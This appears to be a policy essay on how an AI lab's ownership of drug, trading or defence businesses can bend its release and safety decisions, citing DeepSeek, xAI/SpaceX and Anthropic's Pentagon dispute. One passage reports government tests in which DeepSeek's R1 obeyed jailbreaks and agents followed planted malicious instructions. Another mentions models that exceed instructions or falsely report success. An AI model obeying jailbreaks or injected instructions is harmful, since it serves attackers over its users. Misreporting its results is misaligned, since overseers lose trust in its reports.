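Owning drugs could also show the lab how much harm its filter does when it blocks legitimate research. A customer's complaint can go unanswered for months, but a colleague whose experiment has stopped will complain in person. This works only if the lab's scientists use the same filtered version as outside researchers. If the lab exempts them, they will never discover that the filter blocks ordinary cancer research, and the lab may even benefit because the filter slows down other drug companies.

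Anthropic could therefore require its drug teams to work through the Life Sciences Verification Program like everyone else, and record a reason for each exception. The teams would then share their competitors' frustration with bad safeguards and have a stronger motive to get them loosened. But any loosening would also apply to outside organisations and be easier to notice than a private exemption.

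### Drug companies that buy from a competitor

Anthropic's drug-company customers have mostly praised it in public. Novo Nordisk signed a research agreement with Anthropic in September 2026, eleven weeks after Anthropic announced its own drug programmes. Novo's chief executive, Mike Doustdar, said in a statement that "joining forces with Anthropic will supercharge our R&D organization" (Jensen, 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*). Aviv Regev, Genentech's head of research, says on Anthropic's promotional page *Claude Team plan for scientists* that Claude is helping to reshape the company's daily work.

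Compliments in press releases and advertisements are weak evidence, because a company would rarely voice doubts about a supplier there. Drug companies' actions are more informative. Novo Nordisk signed up with Anthropic knowing that it was developing drugs, so it presumably did not see this as much of a threat. Novo Nordisk also works with OpenAI, and could turn to it if Anthropic raised its prices or held back a model.

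In *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions*, EMARKETER suggests that Anthropic may become a competitive threat to drug makers, but says it is far too early to draw sweeping conclusions. A sceptic interviewed by CTech expects that Anthropic's money will buy it many new drug candidates, but that it will then have the same difficulty as everyone else in getting them through clinical trials. Established drug companies know how to run those trials, so Anthropic may be less a threat to them than a partner that needs their help.

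Narasimhan's praise needs to be read with particular care because he was an Anthropic director when he spoke at its June event. The trust that elects a majority of Anthropic's board had appointed him in April 2026. Novartis is also one of Isomorphic's partners. His board seat suggests that at least one large drug company would rather be close to Anthropic than fight it, but other drug companies may wonder whether a competitor's chief executive will hear about their projects.

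Anthropic mainly answers such worries by saying it works on diseases other companies neglect. If no other company sells or plans a treatment, Anthropic can't gain sales by shutting out competitors. This is a fairly good answer today for Mithril's two diseases.

Anthropic's choice of neglected diseases is less convincing as a long-term assurance, because rare diseases can become very profitable. Novartis charges more than $2 million for Zolgensma, a one-time gene therapy for an inherited muscle-wasting disease in children, and in October 2025 it agreed to pay about $12 billion for Avidity Biosciences, which was developing drugs for several other muscle diseases. US law has also rewarded companies that win approval for a drug for a rare childhood disease with a voucher for faster review of another drug. They can sell the voucher, often for around $100 million. What Anthropic learns from neglected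 diseases will also be useful for common ones, and its current choice does not commit it to working on neglected diseases in the future.

The answer also doesn't address confidential information. Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude to analyse its unpublished data, plan trials and estimate their chances of success, according to 龙, in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*. A drug company's private estimate of which of its drugs will fail would be very useful to a competitor. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's drug teams have seen such data, and Anthropic, which sells to most of the industry, would lose a great deal if they did.

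Deutscher reads Anthropic's claim not to compete as a hint that it will license its discoveries to drug companies instead of selling medicines itself. Anthropic could reassure these customers more by promising to offer the licences to all of them on similar terms. They would then have less to fear from its success, and Anthropic would still earn money from a drug that worked.

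## Labs tied to trading and investment firms

Unlike a drug programme, a trading firm can profit from a lab's new model just by knowing that its release is coming.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that inventors can make money by betting on the price changes their inventions will cause. One of his examples was Eli Whitney, who invented a cotton-cleaning machine in the 1790s and earned little from his patent despite years in court. Whitney could instead have bought land suitable for cotton before he announced the machine.

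### Betting on a release

Suppose a lab's new model needs far fewer chips than earlier ones, and its release will cut a chip maker's share price by 10%. The lab's owner also has a fund. The fund borrows $10 billion of the chip maker's shares, sells them, and buys them back more cheaply after the release. This is a short position, and it earns the fund $1 billion. The lab in the earlier examples lost $100 million for each week without a release, so the bet is worth as much as ten weeks of sales. In general, the bet is worth more than selling access if

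*d* × *X* > *L*,

where *X* is the size of the short position, *d* is the fall in the share price and *L* is the profit the lab expects from selling access before competitors catch up. If *L* is $800 million, any position above $8 billion is enough. The owner could then give the model away and still come out ahead.

Most of this profit is a transfer from the chip maker's other investors to the fund. Hirshleifer concluded that such transfers can make an inventor's private reward exceed the invention's value to society. He assumed perfect, costless markets, but a real fund has limited capital and pushes the price down if it sells too quickly.

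That affects the timing of the release. If the fund can sell $500 million of shares a day without attracting attention, it needs 20 trading days to build the position. Each week of waiting adds $2.5 billion to the position, which brings in another $250 million at release, but costs the lab $100 million in sales. The lab therefore waits four weeks longer than it otherwise would, and its testers get extra time as a side effect.

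Once the fund's short position is complete, the incentive reverses and the owner has a reason to avoid delay. If the testers find a problem and ask for another four weeks, the delay costs $400 million in sales, and the chip maker's shares might rise in the meantime. A 7% rise would leave the fund with a paper loss of $700 million, and its brokers could demand cash or close the position. However, the fund also profits if a rival lab's release causes the shares to fall, so the owner has less reason to fear losing the race.

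Before the release, the owner wants secrecy and has a reason to invite fewer outside testers and government officials to see the model, since any of them could leak the news or trade on it. Once the model is out, the owner wants publicity, because each further percentage point off the share price is worth $100 million. It would gain from publishing the model and its methods so that investors could check how little computing power it needs, but also from exaggerating the savings and playing down any safety problem that might put customers off.

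In 2016 the security firm MedSec found flaws in pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical. Instead of telling the manufacturer, it took them to a short seller, Muddy Waters, in return for a share of the profits. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude and published the findings, and the shares fell about 5% that day. US regulators later confirmed that the devices had weaknesses, but patients heard about them months before a repair was available. A lab whose model finds software flaws could make the same kind of bet against many companies.

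### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

The Chinese lab DeepSeek is the closest real case to Hirshleifer's inventor. Liang Wenfeng founded the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015 to trade Chinese shares with machine learning, and by the end of 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan, then about $16 billion. He launched DeepSeek in 2023 with High-Flyer's money (Griessel, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, 2026). According to *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (虎嗅网, 2026), Liang long avoided outside investors because he didn't want to follow their timetable for making money. He described High-Flyer as something like a cash machine and said building large models had no direct connection with finance.

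DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and anyone could download it. Nvidia's shares rose by about 7% over the next three trading days. On 27 January they fell 17%, wiping almost $600 billion off the company's market value, as investors worried that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. Bill Ackman, an American hedge-fund manager, asked publicly whether High-Flyer had made a fortune by betting against Nvidia.

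No evidence has emerged that High-Flyer shorted Nvidia before DeepSeek's release. The fund mainly traded Chinese shares, and DeepSeek had been giving models away since 2023 without moving the market. The delay before Nvidia's shares fell also makes a planned trade less likely. A fund that shorted Nvidia just before the release would have made 14% by the close on 27 January, but the bet would have seemed to be failing for a week. The lack of evidence is not conclusive, because US rules did not require funds to disclose short positions publicly under their own names. The episode shows that a release can move a supplier's share price by more than the 10% in the example.

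DeepSeek may have found it easier to give away R1 because it did not have to worry about lost sales. But a lab does not need a hedge fund to publish its models, since Alibaba has published many of its own despite having a large cloud business to protect. DeepSeek has been much less open about safety, as its D− for information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index suggests.

Independent tests of DeepSeek's 2025 models found weak safeguards. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Software agents built on the updated R1 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.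 The testers work for a government that regards DeepSeek as a rival, but other researchers can download the same model and repeat the tests.

High-Flyer's ownership of DeepSeek probably doesn't explain these results, since Chinese labs that don't belong to a hedge fund got similar grades. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, DeepSeek and Z.ai each got an overall D, and Alibaba got a D−. Trading profits may have freed DeepSeek from customers who would have demanded better safeguards, but Z.ai and Alibaba do have customers and scored no better.

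### What outside money changed

DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, raised about 51 billion yuan (roughly $7.5 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang. According to 虎嗅网, most outside investors joined a partnership that he controls, have no votes in DeepSeek and cannot sell their stakes for five years.

A second round later in the year was about twice as large. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts it at 100 to 105.5 billion yuan and estimates that Liang still holds about 67% of the company. The 31 new partners include the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL, China Mobile and an arm of the broker CITIC Securities. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* adds that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part.

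DeepSeek therefore depends much less on High-Flyer's profits than it did and is less exposed to a bad month in the markets, although the two companies still share a controlling owner. In July 2026 High-Flyer's funds lost more than 20%, and in August DeepSeek raised its peak-hour prices by up to twelvefold. 虎嗅网 suggests the trading loss may have been one reason for the increase, along with rising computing costs. If so, relying on trading income can add to the financial pressure on a lab as well as relieve it. Many of the new investors could use DeepSeek's models in their own businesses, but without votes they have little direct influence over its releases.

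### Trading on one's own plans

US law has no general ban on trading with better information than other people have. It mainly punishes traders who deceive someone they owe a duty to, either the shareholders of the company whose shares they trade or the source of the information. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court considered a lawyer whose firm was advising a company on a planned bid for the food company Pillsbury. He secretly bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. The Court held that he could be guilty of fraud because he had deceived his firm and its client, even though he owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders.

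A company that trades on its own plans does not deceive the source of its information, because the information is its own. So it would usually be legal for a lab to short a chip maker before releasing a cheaper model, unless it had promised the chip maker not to. The table shows how small changes in the facts affect whether a trade is legal.

| Trade | Usual position under US law |
|---|---|
| A lab's fund shorts a supplier, using only the lab's own release plans | Legal |
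| The fund also uses what the supplier told the lab in confidence | Illegal if it breaches the lab's duty to the supplier |
| An employee secretly trades on the release plans for personal gain | Illegal, because the employee deceives the lab |
| A listed lab buys its own shares before announcing a strong model | Illegal if the news would matter to investors |
| The lab lies about its model to push the supplier's shares down | Illegal, as fraud or market manipulation |

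The law therefore does little to discourage the bet in Hirshleifer's argument. It protects investors from deceit but was not designed to stop trading positions from influencing safety decisions.

Employees are in a different position from their employer, and some have already bet on what they knew. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, relaying Wired, reports that OpenAI fired an employee who had used its confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. OpenAI did not reveal what the bets were. Knibbs's *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket* reports that the data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious trades around OpenAI events. In December 2025, four accounts made more than $13,000 in total betting that OpenAI would release a model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2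 on the 11th. The Information describes suspicions that such accounts belong to insiders, but nobody has shown that these four do.

The largest case involves a search engine rather than an AI model. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with making about $1.2 million on the prediction market Polymarket by using confidential data on which celebrities people were searching for, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that in September the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges.

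These sums are tiny compared with a lab's revenue, but they could matter to one person. The law firm Seward & Kissel notes in *When Content Becomes Confidential* that one way to win on a prediction market is to control the outcome. A tester who had bet on a December release would have a personal reason to approve the model that month. Labs can reduce this risk fairly easily by banning such bets, as OpenAI does, though anonymous accounts make a ban hard to enforce.

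### When a trading firm owns part of a lab

A trading firm can also own part of a lab. The American trading firm Jane Street bought shares in Anthropic in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, confirms the purchase. 桦林舞王 (2026), in *美国版“幻方量化”，没做DeepSeek，但押注Anthropic爆赚50倍*, reports that Jane Street paid nearly $100 million for about 3.33 million shares. The sale valued Anthropic at about $16.6 billion, so Jane Street got roughly 0.6% of the company. Jane Street also took part in a later funding round.

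桦林舞王 describes a cycle in which better models improve Jane Street's trading, and the profits pay for more investment in AI. Jane Street plausibly does reinvest in this way, since it also agreed in April 2026 to spend about $6 billion on computing from the cloud company CoreWeave and to buy $1 billion of its shares. But owning shares in Anthropic doesn't by itself give Jane Street a trading advantage, because any trading firm can rent Claude and the shares don't entitle Jane Street to a stronger or earlier version. Jane Street could also hardly influence a release, because its stake is so small and Anthropic's public shareholders have very little say.

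Investors' access to private information is the more realistic concern. While Anthropic was private, it could share its plans with investors who agreed to keep them confidential. Since its shares began trading in November 2026, a US rule called Regulation FD has largely prevented it from giving selected investors important news before everyone else. It can still tell an investor who promises confidentiality, but that investor generally cannot trade on the news.

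The restriction may extend to other companies' shares. Matthew Panuwat, who worked at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it and bought options in a similar company, whose shares rose on the news. In 2024 a federal jury found him liable for insider trading. By the same reasoning, an Anthropic shareholder that learned in confidence of a much more efficient Claude model could break the law by selling CoreWeave shares. Jane Street is free to test a new model as soon as it comes out and trade on what it finds, and there is no public evidence that it has had information any earlier.

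### A lab with its own fund

A lab could also start a fund and trade with its own best model. Trading is probably the business that would give a lab the most reason never to release a model, because a trading advantage disappears when everyone has it. But even trading profits may be too small. Jane Street's net trading revenue was $39.6 billion in 2025, according to 桦林舞王, while Anthropic's annualized sales were $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A lab of Anthropic's size would need one of the most successful funds in history to justify withholding its main model. However, a trading firm probably keeps more of its revenue as profit, so the gap in profits is likely smaller than these figures suggest.

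Liang could have kept R1 for High-Flyer's trading, but he published it in January 2025, which let his competitors use it too. Either he valued open research more than a trading advantage, or R1 offered the fund little advantage because its strategies rely more on patterns in price data than on text.

Selling one model to many funds creates a different danger, because the funds may all make the same mistake. Suppose ten funds each use a different model, and each model makes a serious error on one trading day in 100. If the errors are independent, three or more funds will have errors on the same day about once in 35 years. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same error for each fund, all ten will have errors on the same day two or three times a year.

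Several funds already work with Anthropic. Millennium is building an AI risk analyst with the company, according to 金融界's *千亿美元级对冲基金入局AI* (2026), and Hedgeweek's *ExodusPoint partners with Anthropic* reports another partnership. The funds add their own data and instructions, so their errors would not match completely. A risk analyst shared by many funds is still worrying, because they might all receive advice to sell at once.

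Funds with similar strategies have made losses worse even without sharing an AI model. In the week of 6 August 2007, many American funds that traded on statistical patterns lost heavily while the market as a whole moved little. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo argued in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one or more funds had sold in a hurry, causing losses at funds with similar holdings, which then sold too. Huxiu (虎嗅网) gives a similar account of a market fall in China in July 2026. It says outside events started the fall, and funds that followed the same trends deepened it when they hit their loss limits and sold together.

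A lab with its own fund would have mixed incentives. If it kept its best model to itself, fewer funds would share the same errors. But if it also sold a model to other funds, the lab might be the first to discover a flaw in that model. Its own fund could then trade against customers about to make the mistake, and would earn more the longer the lab delayed telling them.

### Does a better model make money?

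All this assumes that better models produce trading profits, and the evidence is mixed. The best-known recent failure is Situational Awareness, a fund run by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the fund was paying about $18 million a year for Claude to help pick shares, down from $23 million in October.

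Borrowing explains the loss better than bad advice from a model. The fund's holdings reached up to four times its own money, and at that level a 25% fall in prices wipes out all of that money. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September, which implies it had more than quintupled by the end of June. It had also bet heavily on AI companies while they were booming, so neither the gain nor the loss is strong evidence of Claude's skill.

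Chinese computer-driven funds that try to beat a share index did so by an average of 16.75 percentage points in 2025 but only 3.11 points in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网. In July, about nine in ten of China's computer-driven funds lost money. AI kept improving throughout this period, so better technology did not guarantee better returns, perhaps because many funds were using similar methods.

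In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), Weixian Waylon Li and colleagues tested trading strategies based on language models over a longer period and on more shares than earlier studies had, and most of the advantage those studies reported disappeared. The models they tested are now old, and Mannix (2026) reports in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* that newer ones can plausibly help with trading research because they are better at mathematics.

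A better model probably helps a trader most when competitors don't have it. The disappointing results of funds that use widely available AI are therefore only weak evidence that a lab would gain little by trading with a model only it could use.

### The Volcker rule

The United States has already separated most trading for profit from deposit banking. The Volcker rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, bars banks that take insured deposits, and companies under common control with them, from most trading for their own profit. It also limits their stakes in hedge funds. Banks may still trade US government bonds, and they may trade other assets to serve customers or reduce their own risks. Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve, argued that taxpayers who guarantee deposits should not also bear the risk of a bank's speculation, and that a bank that trades for itself has conflicts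 of interest with its customers.

The rule changed what banks held, but its effect on their overall risk is less clear. *Banks as Regulated Traders* (2019), by Antonio Falato, Diana Iercosan and Filip Zikes, used confidential data on banks' trading results and found that large US banks had been heavily exposed to the stock market and cut this exposure after the rule. *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions* (2018), by Jussi Keppo and Josef Korte, found that the affected banks shrank their trading books more than other banks did after the rule was announced, but took more risk elsewhere and ended up no safer.

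The rule also made it harder for other investors to trade corporate bonds that had just lost a good credit rating, according to *The Volcker Rule and Corporate Bond Market Making in Times of Stress* (2018) by Jack Bao, Maureen O'Hara and Xing Zhou. This was because the banks covered by the rule bought and sold less for customers, and other dealers did not fully replace them.

Volcker's point about conflicts of interest applies to labs, though his main argument does not, because labs have no insured deposits. A similar rule could stop a lab and its sister companies from betting on shares that its releases are likely to move, while still letting them protect themselves against ordinary losses. It would need to name those shares or define them clearly, since a powerful model could affect almost any company. Most importantly, it would need to cover sister companies, because a ban on trading by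 labs alone would miss an arrangement like DeepSeek and High-Flyer, where the lab makes the model and a separate company with the same owner could place the bet.

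## Labs tied to military work

A company that builds spy satellites in the United States mostly has one customer, the federal government, while a drug programme or a trading desk can choose among many. The government also decides what the company may tell the public, and it has unusual power to punish a supplier by cancelling contracts, withdrawing security clearances or barring the company from future work.

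These powers affect any lab with a military customer. A lab that sells its model to a defence ministry risks losing those sales, and if its owner also owns a defence contractor, the owner risks the contractor's income too.

### Selling models to the Pentagon

By July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Google and OpenAI had previously ruled out much of this work.

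In 2018, after employees protested against its work on software that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Google's new principles require human oversight and respect for international law, but do not list any forbidden uses. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly also promised the lab's founders that it would keep their technology out of military use, but such a promise depends on the owner's willingness to keep it.

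OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, to help Anduril's systems detect and respond to hostile drones. In February 2026 it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the contract ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, and that it would keep control of its safeguards.

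Neither company owned a weapons maker when it changed its policy, and OpenAI's tie to Anduril is a partnership rather than an ownership stake. Labs can evidently loosen their limits on military work without owning a defence contractor.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX, which launches most of the US government's military satellites, bought xAI in February 2026, giving xAI's investors 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each share they held. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI made up a fifth of the combined company. The lab took the name SpaceXAI that July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026).

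The merger changed who profits from xAI more than who decides what it does. Elon Musk already controlled both companies, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, put his expected share of the votes after the offering at about 82%. But SpaceX's other shareholders now bear xAI's losses. The AI division, which includes the social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, while the satellite internet division made $4.4 billion.

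SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, about a fifth of it ($3.7 billion) from US federal agencies. These include NASA and the disaster agency FEMA, so the share from military and intelligence work must be smaller. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) notes that the total includes revenue from xAI and X, and that the federal share would probably be higher without them. It adds that SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 larger national security missions in 2025. SpaceX also sells the government Starshield, a military version of its satellites that can track targets and warn of missile launches.

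Anthropic may since have become a bigger customer of SpaceX than the government is. In May 2026 it agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, about four times what SpaceX earned from federal agencies in 2025. This makes SpaceX less dependent on the government, though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months.

The rocket business also gives xAI a way to reach military users. Basenor's *Pentagon Deploys xAI's Grok for Government to 1.7M Users* (2026), citing a Pentagon announcement, reports that the department made a version of Grok available through Starshield in August 2026. This does not guarantee that military users will adopt it. Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*, citing Reuters, had earlier reported that federal agencies were slow to adopt Grok.

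### Safety testing before and after the merger

xAI disclosed little about its safety tests before it joined SpaceX. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one about six weeks later. That July, Grok also praised Hitler in public posts, and the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI within a week. A former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) reports that he feared Grok would spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither company had commented when the article appeared. Kim left in September 2025, so even if his claims are true, the merger did not cause the problems he describes.

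After the merger, SpaceX had to warn investors about Grok in its prospectus. The company says it devotes "significant resources" to developing, testing and maintaining its AI, but may not find every problem before it causes harm. It also warns that Grok's less restrained modes, including one called "Unhinged", carry a higher risk of harmful content and regulatory action. The warnings include no test results. After the merger, xAI also received a D for information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index.

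There is therefore no sign that joining a defence contractor made xAI much more open or careful. The comparison can't show the effect of ownership, because Musk controlled both companies throughout and xAI was not very open to begin with.

A military customer may also protect a company from the legal consequences of harm it causes. Civil rights and environmental groups sued xAI over pollution from the gas turbines that power one of its data centres. The US Justice Department sided with xAI in June 2026. Bode and Masnick report in *xai* that it argued that shutting off the turbines would threaten AI innovation "that supports the Department of War's military operations". The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department. A lab that counts on the government's help in court expects to pay for less of the harm it causes, so it has less reason to wait for more testing.

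American law gives military suppliers some protection from liability for design defects. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter crash sued the helicopter's maker over the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. The last condition gives contractors a reason to disclose dangers they know about, but no reason to look for others. It is unclear how a court would apply the rule to a general-purpose model, since the government does not specify in detail how such a model should behave.

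### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic supplied the Pentagon without owning a defence contractor. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

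In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept those terms. Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally decided that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered that Claude be removed from military systems within 180 days.

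Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate laws to label it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, which lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

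The majority in Washington wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work. This reasoning could discourage other labs from adding safeguards. A lab that can change its model to block a dangerous use can also block a use the military wants, so the ability to add safeguards can count as a security risk. SpaceX similarly warns investors that governments may hesitate to rely on its satellite or defence services if they think it could restrict or suspend them.

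Refusing cost Anthropic relatively little in direct sales, because its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The wider damage is harder to measure. Defence contractors can't use Claude for Pentagon work, and other customers may avoid a company in a dispute with the government. But Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly after the designation.

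### Could the owner of a contractor have refused?

Suppose Anthropic's owner had also had a satellite company that depended on the Pentagon. The argument that it would have had to give in rests on four premises:

1. The government can cut the satellite company's income in response to the lab's refusal.
2. The satellite company cannot replace that income by selling to someone else.
3. The owner takes the satellite company's losses into account when it decides what the lab will do.
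4. The expected loss is larger than what the owner would give up to keep the lab's limits.

Whether an owner keeps a lab's limits on surveillance and weapons can depend on how likely the government is to retaliate against the owner's satellite company. Suppose, using invented figures in millions of dollars, that the owner would give up as much as 500 in profit to keep the limits. Keeping them costs the lab a contract worth 200, so without the satellite company the owner would keep them. The satellite company makes a profit of 1,000 a year from government work. If keeping the limits brings a 20% chance of losing three years of that profit, the expected cost rises by 600, to 800, and the owner drops them. If the chance is 5%, the expected cost is 350 and the owner keeps them.

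Governments have used one of Musk's companies to put pressure on another. SpaceX tells investors that Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of its satellite internet service, Starlink, in August 2024 over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not then own. In June 2025, President Trump suggested cancelling the US government's contracts with Musk's companies during a public quarrel with him. A US agency could cancel SpaceX's contracts without proving that the company had done anything wrong, because federal contracts generally let the government end them for its own convenience.

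The government might not carry out such a threat. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2025 that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts after the quarrel and concluded that most were too important to cancel. SpaceX flies 11 of 12 national security missions, which gives it some power over the government. A drone maker with a dozen competitors would have much less, so its owner would have more reason to give in.

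The owner might also care less about the limits in the first place. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" terms shortly before Anthropic refused them, but outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX's contracts influenced that decision or Musk simply had no objection to the terms.

Owning a contractor would therefore make a refusal more expensive, though a lab could still refuse. The effect should be strongest when the contractor is easy to replace, earns most of its profit from the government and is large compared with the lab. This could weaken a lab's limits on how the military uses its model. Giving in to the Pentagon on surveillance would not force a lab to release an unsafe model to the public, but money from military contracts could make it more willing to accept other government demands.

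### What secrecy does to test results

Secrecy law can prevent a lab from publishing test results it wants to share. US law treats much information about nuclear weapons as secret no matter who produces it, so a test of whether a model can help design a nuclear bomb may produce answers the lab cannot legally publish.

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, built a filter to detect dangerous nuclear questions. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the filter had been 96% accurate in preliminary tests, but outsiders could not repeat the government's tests. In this case, secrecy also made the testing better, because uncleared staff at a lab would not have known which answers were dangerous.

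| Information | What the public usually learns | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own tests of a model on general sale | Scores and a summary of the methods | Anyone with access to the model, in part |
| Tests that use secret nuclear or military knowledge | That they took place, and perhaps a broad result | Officials and outside experts with clearance |
| How the military uses the model | Very little | The department's own inspectors and some members of Congress |
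| Military acceptance tests | Sometimes a summary | Pentagon testers and congressional committees |

To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance and a decision by officials that they need that information. An independent tester with clearance may therefore still not learn how the armed forces use a model. An employee who finds a problem in secret work risks prison by telling a journalist, although US law provides channels for reporting it to inspectors and Congress.

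State and European laws allow for this secrecy. California's SB 53 also permits redactions to protect national security, and the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Military acceptance tests could make up for some of the lost openness. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of major weapons under realistic conditions and reports to Congress. Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025. A 2023 Pentagon directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that they be rigorously tested and that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

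These tests mainly measure whether a system does its job. They should help with dangers that worry both the military and the public, such as a model that ignores or exceeds its instructions, fails under attack or reports success when it has failed. They are less likely to help with misuse, because the military may want abilities that a public version blocks. For example, refusing to help break into a computer network is a safeguard in the public version, but the military might treat it as a defect.

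Basenor reports that Grok for Government is approved to handle sensitive but unclassified information. That approval mainly concerns how securely the system stores and processes data, so it provides little evidence about Grok's judgement. The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged the Pentagon for giving Grok access to classified systems despite concerns at the National Security Agency and the General Services Administration. The public has not seen the tests, so it cannot judge whether the Pentagon resolved those concerns.

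### Ramo-Wooldridge and the missile programme

The US Air Force faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it relied for technical advice on a company whose backer wanted to sell it equipment. Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, engineers who had run much of the military work at Hughes Aircraft, founded the company in 1953 with money from Thompson Products, a maker of car and aircraft parts.

In February 1954 a committee of scientists under the mathematician John von Neumann urged the Air Force to speed up its work on long-range nuclear missiles. The Air Force asked Ramo-Wooldridge for help. Ramo recalled in an interview for NASA that officials wanted the new company to drop "any and all plans" and join the effort. According to a declassified paper from the NRO, the US spy satellite agency, neither industry nor the Air Force had enough expertise to manage such a programme. Ramo-Wooldridge quickly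 assembled a team from universities, companies and research laboratories.

Ramo-Wooldridge was responsible for systems engineering and technical direction. It worked out how the engines, guidance and warhead should fit together, helped set the requirements and supervised the companies that built the parts. Its engineers therefore saw those companies' designs and problems up close. The Air Force saw this access as a danger and barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making parts for the missiles it was supervising.

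The ban did not satisfy other manufacturers, who worried that Ramo-Wooldridge would learn their secrets and use them to win other military and space contracts. The company had strong reasons to move into manufacturing, since a large production contract could earn much more than the modest fee for advice. In 1957 it put its missile advisers into a separate division, Space Technology Laboratories. The following year it merged with Thompson Products to form Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, later TRW, and made the laboratories a subsidiary with their own board. By then the laboratories were building spacecraft as well as giving advice.

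A separate board didn't end the complaints, because the profits still went to TRW. In 1959 a congressional committee recommended turning the laboratories into a non-profit organisation. Instead, the Air Force helped to create a new non-profit, the Aerospace Corporation, in June 1960 to advise on missiles and space systems. It had no manufacturing business or shareholders. In 1961 Air & Space Forces Magazine's 'Nonprofits' described a growing group of such advisers. The group included RAND, whose defence contracts were worth about $15 million a year, and MITRE, which was larger.

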